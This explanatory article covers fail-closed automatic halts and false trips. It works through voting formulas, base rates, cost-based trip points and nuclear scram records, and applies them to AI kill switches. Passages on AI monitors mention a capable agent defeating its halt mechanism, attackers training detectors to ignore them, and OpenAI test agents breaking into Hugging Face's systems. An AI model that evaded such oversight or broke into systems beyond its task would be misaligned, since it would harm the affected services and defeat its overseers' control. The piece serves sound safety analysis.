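# Fail-closed automatic halts in AI systems and the cost of false trips

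## What is a fail-closed automatic halt, and what is a false trip?

A fail-closed automatic halt is a safeguard that stops a system without waiting for a person to decide. It acts when a condition crosses a set limit or when the safeguard itself breaks. Refineries and chemical plants have used such halts for decades, and stock exchanges, railways and nuclear reactors have them too. In 2026 many AI developers and legislators took up the idea, under the name "kill switch", as a way to stop an AI system that is causing harm.

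Engineers call an automatic stop a trip. A false trip is a stop when there is no real danger, and a missed trip is a failure to stop when there is. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of how societies stop running machines, uses the red button beside an escalator to show that even a simple stop device can fail in both ways. In February 2026 a man fell at the foot of an escalator in a station near Boston. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the button, and he died ten days later. But anyone can also press the button for no reason, and the sudden stop can injure riders. An automatic halt removes the need for a bystander willing to act, but it does not by itself prevent unwarranted stops.

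### The parts of a halt

Suppose a pipe feeds gas into a tank through a valve. An electric current holds the valve open against a compressed spring. If the current stops for any reason, the spring pushes the valve shut.

A pressure gauge on the tank is the sensor. A small controller provides the decision logic. It compares each reading with a preset value, the trip point, and cuts the current when the reading is higher. The valve is the actuator, the part that physically does the stopping. Lundteigen (2026) describes almost this arrangement in *Safety Instrumented Systems*, a textbook chapter from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, and notes that plants commonly set two limits on the same tank, a lower one that sounds an alarm for the operators and a higher one that trips the valve. The sensor, logic and actuator together make up a safety instrumented system, which engineers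 keep separate from the ordinary controls so that a fault in the controls cannot disable it.

The closed valve is the safe state, which Lundteigen defines as the state where the risk of harm is "sufficiently reduced or eliminated". Designers choose the safe state in advance, and if they choose a stopped state, they assume that stopping is less dangerous than carrying on. That is usually true for a gas pipe but not for an aircraft in flight, where Lundteigen gives the safe state as flying on to the nearest airport.

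The last part is the reset, which lets the system run again. A latching halt stays in the safe state until someone resets it. A self-clearing halt releases as soon as the reading returns to normal, like the thermal cut-out in some household motors, which reconnects once the motor has cooled. The international standard for process plants, IEC 61511, which India adopted unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Functional safety* (2003), makes latching the default. It also calls for a manual means of stopping, such as a push button, that works independently of the decision logic. Latching prevents a plant from restarting into the same danger, perhaps repeatedly. But it also makes a false trip last until someone has investigated and restarted the plant, which can take far longer than the glitch that caused it.

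The gas valve is fail-closed because it is designed to close when the safeguard itself has a fault. A power cut releases the spring that shuts it. A gauge that detects its own malfunction can send a value outside the possible range, and the controller can trip on that value or on a missing signal. A valve that needs current to close would be fail-open, because gas would keep flowing after a power cut, perhaps without anyone knowing that the protection was gone. IEC 61511 allows such parts only with a backup power supply and monitoring that detects a broken circuit or lost power.

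(The words can mislead. A cooling-water valve that springs open when the power fails is "fail-open" to a pipefitter, yet it does what a fail-closed safeguard should, because the fault brings on the safe state. Plant engineers avoid the muddle by saying "fail-safe".)

A drawback of fail-closed design, according to Lundteigen, is that a power cut or lost signal stops the plant even when there is no danger.

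### Five degrees of automation

Halts differ in how much of the decision they leave to software or to people.

Physical or hard-wired trips are at one end of the range of automatic halts. For example, pressure forces a mechanical pressure safety valve open with no computer involved. Norwegian offshore rules require two independent levels of protection for process equipment, and according to Lundteigen the usual pair is an electronic shutdown system and one of these valves. A programming error in the electronic system does not affect the valve.

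The standard example of fixed hardware logic is the watchdog timer, a separate component that receives a regular pulse from a controller and acts if the pulse arrives late or stops. A proposal for AI chips works on the same principle. Hall's September 2026 article *What even is an AI kill switch?* quotes Mark Nitzberg of the University of California, Berkeley, on a "keep-alive" message that each data-centre chip would have to receive every minute to keep operating. This is fail-closed in the strict sense, because a lost connection would stop the chip just as a deliberate order would.

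Decisions made by software are in the middle. They range from a programmable safety controller comparing a pressure with a number to an AI model reading another AI's actions and judging whether they look like sabotage. AI safety researchers have long called the second kind of arrangement a tripwire; *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (2026) describes it as monitoring an AI for dangerous "thoughts" or actions. The two differ greatly in practice because pressure is a physical quantity with a known bursting point, while an AI monitor typically produces a score for something nobody can measure directly, such as intent. Someone has to pick the score at which to act.

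Another kind of stop happens unless a person cancels it. Under an OpenAI rule of this type, staff should pause an AI's activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. The default is to stop, although a person still has to carry it out. The last kind is a stop that a person orders, for example with the escalator button or the emergency push buttons around an oil platform. The *AI Kill Switch Act*, a July 2026 bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would let a cabinet secretary order a shutdown.

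Most so-called AI kill switches in 2026 relied on software, on a person's failure to object, or on a person's order. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) gives examples. Anthropic's automated monitoring can flag suspicious behaviour, stall risky actions and alert staff. "Agent Kill Switch", a product from Salesforce's MuleSoft, lets an operator halt a single request, a session, an agent or a whole company account, and then blocks the credentials that the agent needs. The only hardware design in the article is a 2024 proposal by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, for chips that would run only with a valid licence. Versions of the technology exist, but they would need hardening against determined attempts to bypass them.

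Written policies also refer to triggers. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025), for example, recommends measurable levels of AI capability, such as the ability to replicate autonomously, that "trigger specific required responses", including a halt to development. Such a threshold does not halt anything automatically unless someone connects it to a mechanism. Otherwise, people must run the test, accept the result and act on it.

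### Why some want the stop in hardware

One argument for automatic halts is speed, because software can issue many commands in the second and many more in the 30 minutes a team may have to assess an alert. Ma and Forzani (2026), in *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, propose circuits inside a chip that would restrict its memory resources, and they say the switch would take a single clock cycle once the trigger arrives. It is hard to say how often such speed would matter. In July 2026, OpenAI agents under test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Axios, OpenAI says its present monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. If so, people could have taken half an hour to decide and still acted in time, provided they believed the alert.

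The safeguard's independence from the system it halts matters more. Process plants already require this independence to protect against faults, but an AI system might also work against the safeguard. Perez writes that a train resists stopping only through momentum, whereas a capable agent can model the mechanism meant to halt it and act to defeat it. Ma and Forzani point out that the permissions to run commands and change files, which make an AI agent useful, may also let it reach safeguards that run in the same software. They therefore aim to move enforcement below any layer the AI can touch.

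However, hardware secures only the mechanism that carries out a halt. Something must still detect the danger, which Ma and Forzani treat as a separate research question. They suggest either a classifier on the chip, which depends on progress in understanding what goes on inside AI models, or a cryptographically signed message from a trusted outside authority. With a signed message, software or a person still decides when to halt, and the hardware only carries out the decision. This makes the halt harder to evade but no more accurate at distinguishing danger from normal work. Ma and Forzani also object to shutting down a whole chip, because that stops harmless jobs on the same hardware and creates a single point of failure. Their own mechanism slows the chip instead.

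### Where one can stop an AI system

Unlike a gas pipe, an AI service has no obvious place for a shutoff valve. It runs on chips in data centres, reaches users over networks, and acts through accounts and software tools that often belong to other companies. In *AI Kill Switches*, a November 2026 guide for policymakers from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji sort the possible stops by "intervention level", from the hardware and physical infrastructure to the software and communications through which an AI system acts. They acknowledge that these levels map only roughly onto the technical layers of an AI system.

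Each level has one or more owners, who have the technical control to carry out the stop and need not be the company that built the AI. Each level also allows narrow and broad actions, and broader ones cause more collateral disruption. At the network level, an owner might block one internet address for a while or cut the connections among many addresses. At the infrastructure level, an owner might disconnect anything from a single chip to an entire data centre.

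The right level depends on the incident. Feldgoise and colleagues list address filtering, limits on access to the model's programming interface, and chip disconnection among the measures against a malicious customer of a commercial model. If an agent has escaped its test environment without its operator's knowledge, different owners may have to coordinate several broader stops at once. Anyone issuing a shutdown order therefore has to establish where the incident originates, the least disruptive measure that would end it, who controls that measure, and how to verify that it worked. These questions are hard to answer in a hurry. The designers of an automatic halt have to answer them in advance, and if they guess too broadly, each false trip stops far more than it needed to.

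### Where false trips come from

False trips have many names in engineering, including spurious trip, nuisance trip and premature closure. *Spurious activation of safety instrumented systems in the oil and gas industry* (Lundteigen and Rausand, 2008) separates three events that everyday usage treats as one. Lundteigen and Rausand's lecture slides, *Spurious Operation and Spurious Trips*, take their definitions from that article. A spurious operation is one component acting without cause, a spurious trip is the whole safety function acting without cause, and a spurious shutdown is a partial or full stop of the process. One event need not lead to the next. If a plant requires two gauges out of three to agree before it trips, a single bad gauge does not trip the plant by itself. Engineers call this kind of rule voting, or M-out-of-N, because the halt acts when at least M of N independent channels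 signal for it.

A faulty component is the most familiar source of false trips. A valve closes by itself, or a self-test finds a fault that would have disabled the safeguard, and the fail-closed design stops the plant. Voting among channels helps as long as they fail separately, but it helps much less against a common-cause failure, where one fault, such as the loss of a shared power supply, affects several channels at once.

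A halt can also trip on a harmless event while all its components are working. Lundteigen and Rausand give the example of a fire detector that responds to the flame of a welding torch. The detector correctly senses a flame, but there is no fire to put out. They distinguish this from sunlight reflecting off a surface, which the system wrongly identifies as a fire. Adding detectors of the same type may not fix either problem, since they all receive the same light. How often such trips occur depends heavily on the base rate, which is the share of checked cases that involve real danger. When danger is rare, most alarms can be false even if the detector is good. An AI monitor that flags a security researcher's legitimate work is much like the fire detector that responds to the torch.

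Lundteigen and Rausand's scheme leaves out halts that someone triggers on purpose. The prankster at the escalator does this, and so could an attacker who learns which input makes a monitor trip. An attacker may also be able to trigger a fail-closed halt just by blocking the signal it depends on. Anyone able to interrupt Nitzberg's keep-alive message, for example, could stop the chips without forging an order. Unlike a worn valve or a welder, an attacker can adapt when the designers change the halt.

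Evidence on AI systems so far concerns missing stops more than mistaken ones. Perez had two language models code about 1,400 reported incidents of AI harm, and no stop occurred in roughly 80 percent of the 1,213 incidents kept for analysis. These incidents are missed trips only where a halt was already in place. Reports of AI harm are also a poor source of evidence on false trips, because halting a harmless system may never lead to such a report. The longer record from plants, exchanges and hospitals is more useful for studying how often false trips happen and what their consequences are.

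### What a false trip costs

Industry sources disagree about how serious a false trip is, depending on whether they consider safety or production. IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, classes a false trip as a "safe failure" because the equipment ends up in its safe state. OREDA, a reliability data source for the oil and gas industry, classes it as a critical failure because it interrupts production.

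The first effect of a false trip is lost service, which grows with the breadth of the halt and the time to reset. Lundteigen and Rausand also warn of hazardous events during start-up and of excessive stress on equipment each time it shuts down and restarts. Sometimes the false trip itself causes an accident, as when an airbag inflates on the motorway and makes the driver lose control. A halt that outsiders can trigger also lets them shut a system down without taking control of it.

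False trips also reduce people's trust in the halt. After many false alarms, people respond more slowly or not at all, an effect known as alarm fatigue. They may also bypass the halt by switching it off or overriding it so that the system can keep running. Some bypassing is legitimate, because technicians have to test a safeguard without stopping the plant each time. As an example of good design, IEC 61511 describes a bypass that raises an alarm while it is active.

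## How is the balance between missed trips and false trips calculated?

Engineers can use the failure rates of a halt's parts to estimate how often it will miss a real danger and how often it will trip for nothing. They treat each sensor and its wiring as one channel and use four numbers. D is the rate at which a channel becomes unable to trip and nobody notices. T is the time between the tests that reveal such failures. S is the rate at which a channel breaks and signals a trip when there is no danger. R is the time staff need to find and repair a channel that has failed in this second way.

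IEC 61508 contains formulas for missed trips. IEC 61511 requires the plant to specify a maximum acceptable rate of false trips, but neither standard explains how to calculate the false trip rate. Ye (2020), in *Deriving Spurious Trip Rate Formulae*, thinks this omission has worsened safety engineers' neglect of the subject. The usual formulas for false trips come from textbooks and industry handbooks.

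### Missed trips

A jammed valve can go unnoticed until someone tests it or needs it. If a channel fails at a steady rate D, the chance that it has failed by time t after the last test is 1 − e^(−Dt), which is very close to Dt when Dt is small. If T is the time between tests, this chance rises almost linearly from zero just after one test to DT just before the next. Danger could arise at any point in between, so engineers use the average, DT/2. The engineer William Mostia, in Control Global's *The ins and outs of safety integrity level reliability calculations*, writes that this approximation works well when DT is below 0.1.

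The standards call this figure the average probability of failure on demand. *Calculation of PFD using RBD*, a set of lecture slides by Lundteigen and Rausand, explains that it is also the average share of time for which the safeguard is out of action. At a value of 0.005, the plant runs unprotected for about 44 hours a year without anyone knowing.

A second channel can help or hurt, depending on the voting arrangement. *Comparison of Voting Arrangements in SIS* (2018), a paper from the safety consultancy Kenexis, compares the channels to switches in a circuit that must stay live for the plant to run. In 1-out-of-2 voting, the switches are in series, so either one can cut the current. In 2-out-of-2 voting, they are in parallel, so the current stops only when both open.

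A 1-out-of-2 halt misses a danger only if both channels have failed. The chance of that at time t is (Dt)², and its average between tests is (DT)²/3. Squaring the single-channel average instead would give (DT)²/4, which is lower because it ignores the fact that staff test both channels on the same day, so both are most likely to have failed just before the next test. Mostia accepts either method but notes that industry commonly uses the first, which is more cautious.

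A 2-out-of-2 halt fails if either channel has failed, so its chance of a missed trip is DT, twice that of a single channel. A 2-out-of-3 halt fails when any two channels have failed. There are three possible pairs, and each contributes (DT)²/3, for a total of (DT)².

### False trips

A single channel causes false trips at the rate S. With 1-out-of-2 voting, either channel can stop the plant alone, so the rate doubles to 2S.

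With 2-out-of-2 voting, the two channels together misfire 2S times a year, but a single misfire doesn't stop the plant. A false trip happens only if the other channel also misfires before staff repair the first, which has a probability of about SR, so the false trip rate is about 2S × SR, or 2S²R. With 2-out-of-3 voting, the first misfire comes at a rate of 3S and either of the two remaining channels can complete the trip, so the rate is about 3S × 2SR, or 6S²R.

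An M-out-of-N halt can still trip after N − M channels have gone dead, and it can tolerate M − 1 misfiring channels without tripping falsely. These two numbers add up to N − 1, so each extra channel lets the halt tolerate one more fault, and the choice of M determines whether that protects against missed trips or false ones. Ye found that an industry technical report gave an incorrect false-trip formula for 2-out-of-4 voting because it overlooked the reversal between the two kinds of failure.

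### A worked example

Suppose each channel has one hidden failure per century (D = 0.01 per year) and one misfire per decade (S = 0.1 per year). Staff test the channels once a year and repair a misfiring one within 8 hours (about 0.0009 years).

| Voting | Missed trips: formula | Average chance of a missed trip | False trips: formula | False trips per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1-out-of-1 | DT/2 | 0.005 (1 in 200) | S | 0.1 (one in 10 years) |
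| 1-out-of-2 | (DT)²/3 | 0.000033 (1 in 30,000) | 2S | 0.2 (one in 5 years) |
| 2-out-of-2 | DT | 0.01 (1 in 100) | 2S²R | 0.000018 (one in 55,000 years) |
| 2-out-of-3 | (DT)² | 0.0001 (1 in 10,000) | 6S²R | 0.000055 (one in 18,000 years) |

Nobody should plan on one false trip in 18,000 years, because that figure depends on staff noticing within hours that one channel disagrees with the other two. The refining trade magazine PTQ (2024) prints formulas that in effect replace the repair time with half the test interval, as if a misfiring channel stayed in place until the next test. With the same failure rates, these formulas give about 0.024 false trips a year for the 2-out-of-3 halt, or one in 42 years. Most of the protection that voting provides against false trips therefore depends on an alarm that reports disagreement between channels and on someone acting on it.

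Fail-closed design also raises S. If a channel trips whenever it detects a fault in itself, Ye adds the rate of those detected faults to S. *SIL Calculations* (2024), by the 61508 Association, a British group of companies that apply the standard, includes a worked example with pressure transmitters. Each transmitter has 0.5 safe failures and 0.8 self-detected dangerous failures per million hours. Tripping on both would raise its false-trip rate from 0.5 to 1.3 per million hours, a factor of 2.6. In return, the plant would not keep running on a transmitter known to be faulty.

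### When the channels fail together

The formulas so far treat the channels as independent, but real channels often share a manufacturer, a power supply, a maintenance crew and the weather. Engineers usually account for this with beta, the share of failures that affect all the channels at once. These shared failures act like one extra channel whose failure makes the whole group fail, whatever the voting rule. For 2-out-of-3, the chance of a missed trip becomes roughly (DT)² + beta × DT/2, and the false-trip rate becomes 6S²R + beta × S.

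With beta at 5%, the chance of a missed trip in the example rises from 0.0001 to 0.00035. Shared failures account for 0.00025 of the new total, more than two thirds. (A stricter calculation, which also removes shared failures from the first term, gives 0.00034.) The false trip rate rises far more, from 0.000055 to about 0.005 a year, or one in 200 years, and nearly all of it is due to common causes. A fourth identical sensor would therefore do little to improve this halt further. Mostia recommends channels of different design where common causes are significant.

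Five percent is probably optimistic. In *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*, Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015) reviewed about 12,000 maintenance notifications from six oil and gas installations, mostly to replace figures based on expert judgement and nuclear data. They suggest shares between 11% and 20%, depending on the equipment, compared with 5% to 7% in the industry's handbook. For pressure gauges and similar transmitters they suggest 15%, which would raise the chance of a missed trip in the example to 0.00085. The installations differed widely, and some had no common-cause failures at all for certain equipment, so an average may fit a given plant badly.

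Those figures concern dangerous failures that stay hidden. Lundteigen and Rausand point out that the share for false trips may be different because the causes differ. For example, a stuck actuator can keep a valve from closing but cannot make it close too early. The estimate of 0.005 false trips a year is therefore less certain than the matching estimate for missed trips.

Sensors are also only part of a halt. The 61508 Association's example has three pressure transmitters, duplicated logic and two shutdown valves. The chances of failure for the three stages add up to 0.0013, and the valves contribute about 80% of that. When the association multiplies beta for the 2-out-of-3 transmitters by 1.5, as the standard requires, the total rises only to 0.0014. When it also assumes that the yearly tests find 85% of hidden faults in the valves and 90% in the transmitters, instead of all of them, the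 total rises to 0.0034. The halt would then fail once in about 295 demands, compared with once in 777 in the original calculation.

### Why plants often choose two out of three

According to Kenexis, a single channel is still the most common arrangement, and plants should use one wherever it meets their targets. Where it does not, the simple formulas show that a 2-out-of-3 halt is much better than a single channel on both missed trips and false trips. A 1-out-of-2 halt has a third of the missed trips of 2-out-of-3, but more false trips than a single channel. A 2-out-of-2 halt has a third of the false trips of 2-out-of-3, but more missed trips than a single channel.

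Common-cause failure strengthens the case for a 2-out-of-3 halt. With beta at 5%, the 1-out-of-2 halt in the example has a 0.00028 chance of a missed trip and about 0.2 false trips a year. The 2-out-of-3 halt has a 0.00035 chance of a missed trip and 0.005 false trips a year, so its calculated chance of a missed trip is slightly higher, but it has one fortieth of the false trips. Even with the standard's larger beta for three channels, its chance of a missed trip would be only about 1.7 times that of the 1-out-of-2 halt.

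The third sensor costs money, and some plants have tried to save that money. *What Is the Real Risk Reduction for 3 Sensors*, a 2021 conference paper, describes facilities that use the same three sensors to control the process and to trip it. The paper argues that each use is acceptable on its own but objects to combining them, since a sensor fault could then both cause the danger and weaken the protection against it.

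The share of trips that are false depends on how often real danger occurs. If the pressure becomes dangerous once in ten years, half of the single-channel halt's trips are false. With 2-out-of-3 voting, about 1 trip in 20 is false.

Voting does not prevent false trips that occur when, for example, a welding torch sets off flame detectors. Lundteigen and Rausand add these false demands to the trip rate as a separate term. If welders trip the detectors once a year, the total rate is almost the same whether broken sensors cause a trip once in 200 years or once in 18,000. To reduce false demands, the designer has to change what the halt measures or the value at which it acts.

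### Choosing the trip point

Doctors face the same choice when they test for glaucoma by measuring pressure in the eye. *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* (Swets, Dawes and Monahan, 2000) gives an illustration in which healthy eyes have readings from 0 to 40 and diseased eyes from 10 to 50, so a reading between 10 and 40 could come from either. A doctor who diagnoses glaucoma at readings of 30 or more will miss some patients and wrongly diagnose some healthy people. A lower cutoff catches more cases but also misdiagnoses more healthy people, and a higher one does the reverse. CREATE (2022), a security research centre at the University of Southern California, describes the same overlap in the scores governments use to identify dangerous air passengers, and expects it to remain however accurate the algorithm is.

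Statisticians plot the trade-off as a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The horizontal axis shows the share of harmless cases that trip the halt, and the vertical axis shows the share of dangerous cases that do. Each possible trip point gives one point on the curve. The curve runs from the bottom left corner, where the halt never trips, to the top right, where it always does. For a useless detector the curve is a straight diagonal, and for a better one it bows towards the top left. Changing the trip point only moves the halt along its curve. To raise the curve, designers need better evidence, such as a second measurement that separates harmless from dangerous cases more cleanly.

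Swets and colleagues also give an example from breast cancer screening. If doctors follow up every woman whose estimated chance of cancer is above 5%, they might catch 80 of every 100 cancers and alarm 20 of every 100 healthy women. With a cutoff of 2%, they would catch 95 and alarm 50, so they would find 15 more of every 100 cancers but alarm 30 more of every 100 healthy women.

The word "per" matters here, because there are far more healthy women than women with cancer. The share of trips that are genuine depends on the base rate:

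genuine share = (b × h) / (b × h + (1 − b) × f)

Here b is the base rate, h is the share of dangerous cases the halt catches, and f is the share of harmless cases that trip it. The top of the fraction represents genuine trips, and the bottom represents all trips.

The table below shows points along one curve, from a strict trip point to a lenient one. The calculation assumes that the scores of dangerous and harmless cases form two bell curves of equal width, spaced to match both cancer-screening cutoffs.

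| Harmless cases that trip the halt | Dangerous cases caught | Genuine share of trips if 1 case in 10 is dangerous | Genuine share if 1 case in 1,000 is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 8% | 90% | 7% |
| 1% | 26% | 74% | 2.5% |
| 5% | 51% | 53% | 1% |
| 20% | 80% | 31% | 0.4% |
| 50% | 95% | 17% | 0.2% |

If only 1 case in 1,000 is dangerous, most trips are false at every setting in the table. At the strictest setting shown, which misses 92% of dangerous cases, 13 of every 14 trips are false. A trip point strict enough to make most trips genuine would catch at most about 1 in 1,000 of the dangerous cases.

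In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (2000) works through this problem for a small computer network that writes a million log records a day, 20 of them from break-ins. If a detector flags all 20 and wrongly flags 1 in 100,000 of the others, about two thirds of its alarms are genuine. If it wrongly flags 1 in 1,000, the genuine share falls to about 2%. The detection rate affects this share much less. Catching only 70% of the break-in records, at the lower false-alarm rate, would reduce it from about two thirds to 58%. The same arithmetic applies to a monitor that reads millions of mostly harmless actions by AI agents.

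### Putting a price on each error

A low genuine share does not prove that the trip point is wrong, since one missed danger may cost more than hundreds of false trips. Decision theory turns this into a rule. If p is the probability that the present case is dangerous, the operator should halt when

p × cost of a miss > (1 − p) × cost of a false trip

The halt should trip when the expected loss from carrying on is greater than the expected loss from stopping. If a miss causes 99 times as much loss as a false trip, the two expected losses are equal when the chance of danger is 1%, so the halt should trip at any chance above that. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, gives the example of a bank that can be right to refuse a large card payment even though the payment is probably legitimate.

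Applied to the curve above, the rule can justify a large number of false trips. With a base rate of 1 in 1,000 and a miss that costs as much as 1,000 false trips, having no halt would cost the equivalent of 1,000 false trips per 1,000 cases. Setting the halt to trip on 1% of harmless cases lowers the expected cost to about 750. At 20% it is about 400, which is close to the lowest possible, and at 50% it rises again to about 550. The best setting produces around 250 trips for every genuine one. If a miss costs only as much as 100 false trips, the best setting is near 1%, and the halt lowers the expected cost by only about a sixth, which may not be enough to justify building it.

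The costs of missed trips and false trips should be measured from the same starting point. Elkan found that the stated costs in a well-known set of loan data contradicted one another because different outcomes had been measured from different starting points. The same mistake is easy to make with halts, because a trip causes downtime whether or not the danger is real. The cost of a miss should therefore be the cost of the damage minus the cost of the downtime that a trip would have caused. The rule then simplifies to halting when the probability of real danger times the cost of the damage is greater than the cost of the downtime.

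### Where the rule strains

The rule needs a real probability for p, but many monitors produce only a score. A score may rank more dangerous cases higher and still be useless as a value for p. *To do or not to do* (2021), a paper on decisions under unequal costs, makes having a real probability a condition of using the rule. Elkan describes a common type of classifier that tends to rank cases correctly but whose estimates cluster near 0 and 1, and advises finding its threshold by trial on real cases.

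Even if a detector's probabilities are correct for one base rate, they become wrong when the base rate changes. Developers often train a detector on roughly equal numbers of dangerous and harmless examples, because dangerous ones are scarce. Elkan derives a formula to correct for the difference between the base rates in training and in use. If such a detector reports a 99% chance of danger, but only 1 case in 1,000 is dangerous in actual use, the corrected chance is about 9%. An operator who trusted the 99% figure would expect almost every trip to be genuine, but most would be false.

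The costs may be just as uncertain. *Misses vs. False Alarms in High-Stakes Decisions* (Herzog, 2016) says that decision-makers in health care are often unable or unwilling to state how many false alarms they would accept to avoid one miss, and that some do not know they have made such a choice. But any trip point implies an answer. A cutoff of 5% implies that a miss is 19 times as costly as a false alarm, and a cutoff of 2% implies that it is 49 times as costly. Calculating this ratio from the cutoff at least gives people a number to argue about. Some standard measures of a model's usefulness also have cost assumptions built in, and *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models* (2025) warns that these may not suit the setting.

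The rule is also hard to apply when the possible loss is very large. If a missed trip would do a billion times as much harm as a false trip, then under the rule the system should halt whenever the chance of disaster is above one in a billion. Nobody can measure a probability that small. A run of 3,000 similar cases without a disaster rules out, with 95% confidence, only a chance above about 1 in 1,000. The decision therefore depends almost entirely on a guess, and a slightly higher guess would keep the system stopped permanently.

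An adversary can change the odds after the designer has set the trip point. Elkan's correction works only if dangerous cases still look the way they did in the training data, and attackers have good reason to make them look different. Axelsson describes attackers who gradually train a detector to treat their behaviour as normal. He also repeats old security advice to break in during working hours, when staff are used to false alarms and respond less carefully. In both cases the detection rate measured in testing no longer applies to the halt in use, and the designer may not find out until after an attack.

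One partial remedy is to wait for more evidence before acting. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes waiting-time policies as a compromise between acting on every signal, which costs too much when attackers are few, and ignoring the signals, which makes the detector pointless. Waiting is suitable when an intruder needs days to do damage, but not when the pressure in a tank is rising by the second.

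### Precaution and its price

Some people would therefore set trip points by precaution, without weighing missed trips against false trips in each case. Process safety already does this in part. The plant first sets a target for missed trips, called a safety integrity level. At the lowest level, the halt may fail between 1 in 10 and 1 in 100 of the times it is needed, and at the highest, fewer than 1 in 10,000. The designer has to meet the target however inconvenient the false trips are, and then tries to reduce them.

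The case for precaution is strongest when the possible harm is permanent and its probability unknown. A plant that stops for no reason can restart, usually at a cost its owner can estimate, but a destroyed plant or a dead worker cannot be restored. If the designer has to guess p, guessing too high wastes some production, while guessing too low may lead to a disaster. The cost rule already allows for some of this, because a higher cost of a miss lowers the trip point. Supporters of precaution want an additional margin to cover errors in the numbers.

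The main objection is that false trips are dangerous as well as expensive. Ye notes that they can lead to mistakes during restarts and to bypassing. In the worked example, if real danger arises once in ten years, choosing 1-out-of-2 voting over 2-out-of-3 for its lower chance of a missed trip prevents about 7 accidents in a million years of operation but adds almost 200,000 false trips. If more than about 1 in 30,000 of the extra restarts ends in a comparable accident, 1-out-of-2 voting is more dangerous than 2-out-of-3.

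Bypassing the halt would cancel the benefit even sooner. The 1-out-of-2 halt reduces the plant's unprotected time by about 35 minutes a year compared with the 2-out-of-3 halt, or by less than two hours if the designer applies the standard's larger beta for three channels. If an operator who is tired of a false trip every five years switches the halt off for one afternoon a year, the plant loses more protection than it gained from the 1-out-of-2 design. The objection is much weaker when either design is compared with a single channel, which leaves the plant unprotected for about 40 more hours a year.

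## What does the record of plants and reactors show?

Nuclear power has the best public record of emergency shutdowns, because American reactor operators have to report them to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Unplanned shutdowns are now less than a tenth as common as in the mid-1980s. Only a small share of the recent ones seem to have been false in the strict sense. Most followed a real fault, often in the pumps and turbines rather than the reactor. The record for oil, gas and chemical plants is much thinner.

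### How a reactor trips

Engineers call a reactor trip a scram. The NRC's *Operating Reactor Scram Trending* defines it as a sudden shutdown, usually by rapid insertion of control rods, which absorb neutrons and stop the chain reaction. In a typical pressurised-water reactor, the most common American type, electromagnets hold the rods above the core. Three or four channels measure each important quantity, such as coolant pressure or the water level in a steam generator. When two channels for the same quantity pass the trip point, the protection system cuts power to a coil in each of two circuit breakers. The breakers are in series, so if either opens, the magnets lose current and the rods fall.

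This design uses 2-out-of-3 or 2-out-of-4 voting for the sensors, which limits false trips, and 1-out-of-2 voting for the breakers, which limits missed trips.

A tripped reactor still depends on working equipment, because its fuel keeps producing heat after the chain reaction stops and pumps have to carry that heat away.

### From seven trips to fewer than one

The NRC's main indicator is the number of unplanned scrams, automatic and manual, per 7,000 critical hours. A critical hour is one in which the chain reaction sustains itself. According to the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, 7,000 hours represents a year's operation for a typical plant (*The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the U.S. Nuclear Industry*, 2020). A reactor with two scrams in 8,000 critical hours scores 1.75. Dividing by critical hours keeps a plant from scoring well merely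 because it was shut down for half the year.

In 1980 the median American plant had 7.3 unplanned automatic scrams. By 1998 the median was zero, and it stayed there through 2000. NEI also gives yearly national totals, which include manual trips.

| Year | Unplanned reactor trips in the United States |
|---|---|
| 1988 | 285 |
| 1993 | 173 |
| 1998 | 80 |
| 2003 | 113 |
| 2008 | 71 |
| 2013 | 69 |
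| 2019 | 48 |

Much of the fall in automatic scrams came before 1988. The NRC's *Fact Sheet on Plant Safety Performance After the TMI-2 Accident* reports over 500 in 1985 and about 50 in fiscal 2007.

The latest figures, from NukeWorker's *Operating Reactor Scrams*, an unofficial tally of NRC reports, show 779 scrams between January 2011 and 10 November 2026. The last five full years averaged 41 a year, and 2026 had 19 by that date. If about 95 reactors each run for about 8,000 hours a year, 41 scrams a year is roughly 0.4 per 7,000 critical hours.

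Operators ordered about 40% of those 779 scrams themselves. Whether a scram is manual or automatic can depend on small differences in timing. At Wolf Creek in Kansas in October 2010, a supervisor ordered a manual trip because the plant could not reduce power fast enough for its remaining water supply, but the automatic trip came one second before the manual one.

### How many were false?

An unplanned trip can be a correct response to real danger. In *Design to Achieve Fault Tolerance and Resilience*, Quinn, Bockhorst and colleagues (2012) searched the reports of 383 reactor trips between January 2007 and July 2012 and identified 96 that a better system or procedure might have prevented. In many of these, the danger signal was real. The largest group, 26 trips, began in the controls that regulate the water supply to the steam generators or the reactor. When those controls fail and the water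 level drops, the protection system should trip the reactor, even if better controls would have made the trip unnecessary.

The protection system itself caused only 16 trips, about 4% of the total. At least one of these was not strictly false. At Brunswick 1 in 2010, the water level really had dropped below the trip point, because parts installed in 1977 had delayed a signal that should have slowed the plant down. Quinn and colleagues did not set out to classify every trip as true or false, so some of the other 367 may also have been false. The 4% figure is therefore a rough guide to how often the protection system caused a trip, rather than a measured false-trip rate.

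Fifteen of the 16 happened during testing or maintenance. To test a channel, technicians often put it in the tripped position, where it counts as one vote for a shutdown. A 2-out-of-4 system then needs only one more vote from the other three channels, and a 2-out-of-3 system only one more from the other two. During a test at Braidwood 2 in 2009, a momentary spike on a second channel provided the remaining vote needed for a shutdown. Investigators found no human error or broken part that could explain the spike, and named the design of the protection system as the root cause.

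An event at the Dresden 3 reactor in 2010 is an example of fail-closed design. Staff were following a procedure for switching the protection system's power supply when a circuit that protects a monitor's power supply from voltage spikes blew a fuse. The monitor lost power, and a relay dropped out and produced half of a trip signal. Staff never found the source of the electrical noise.

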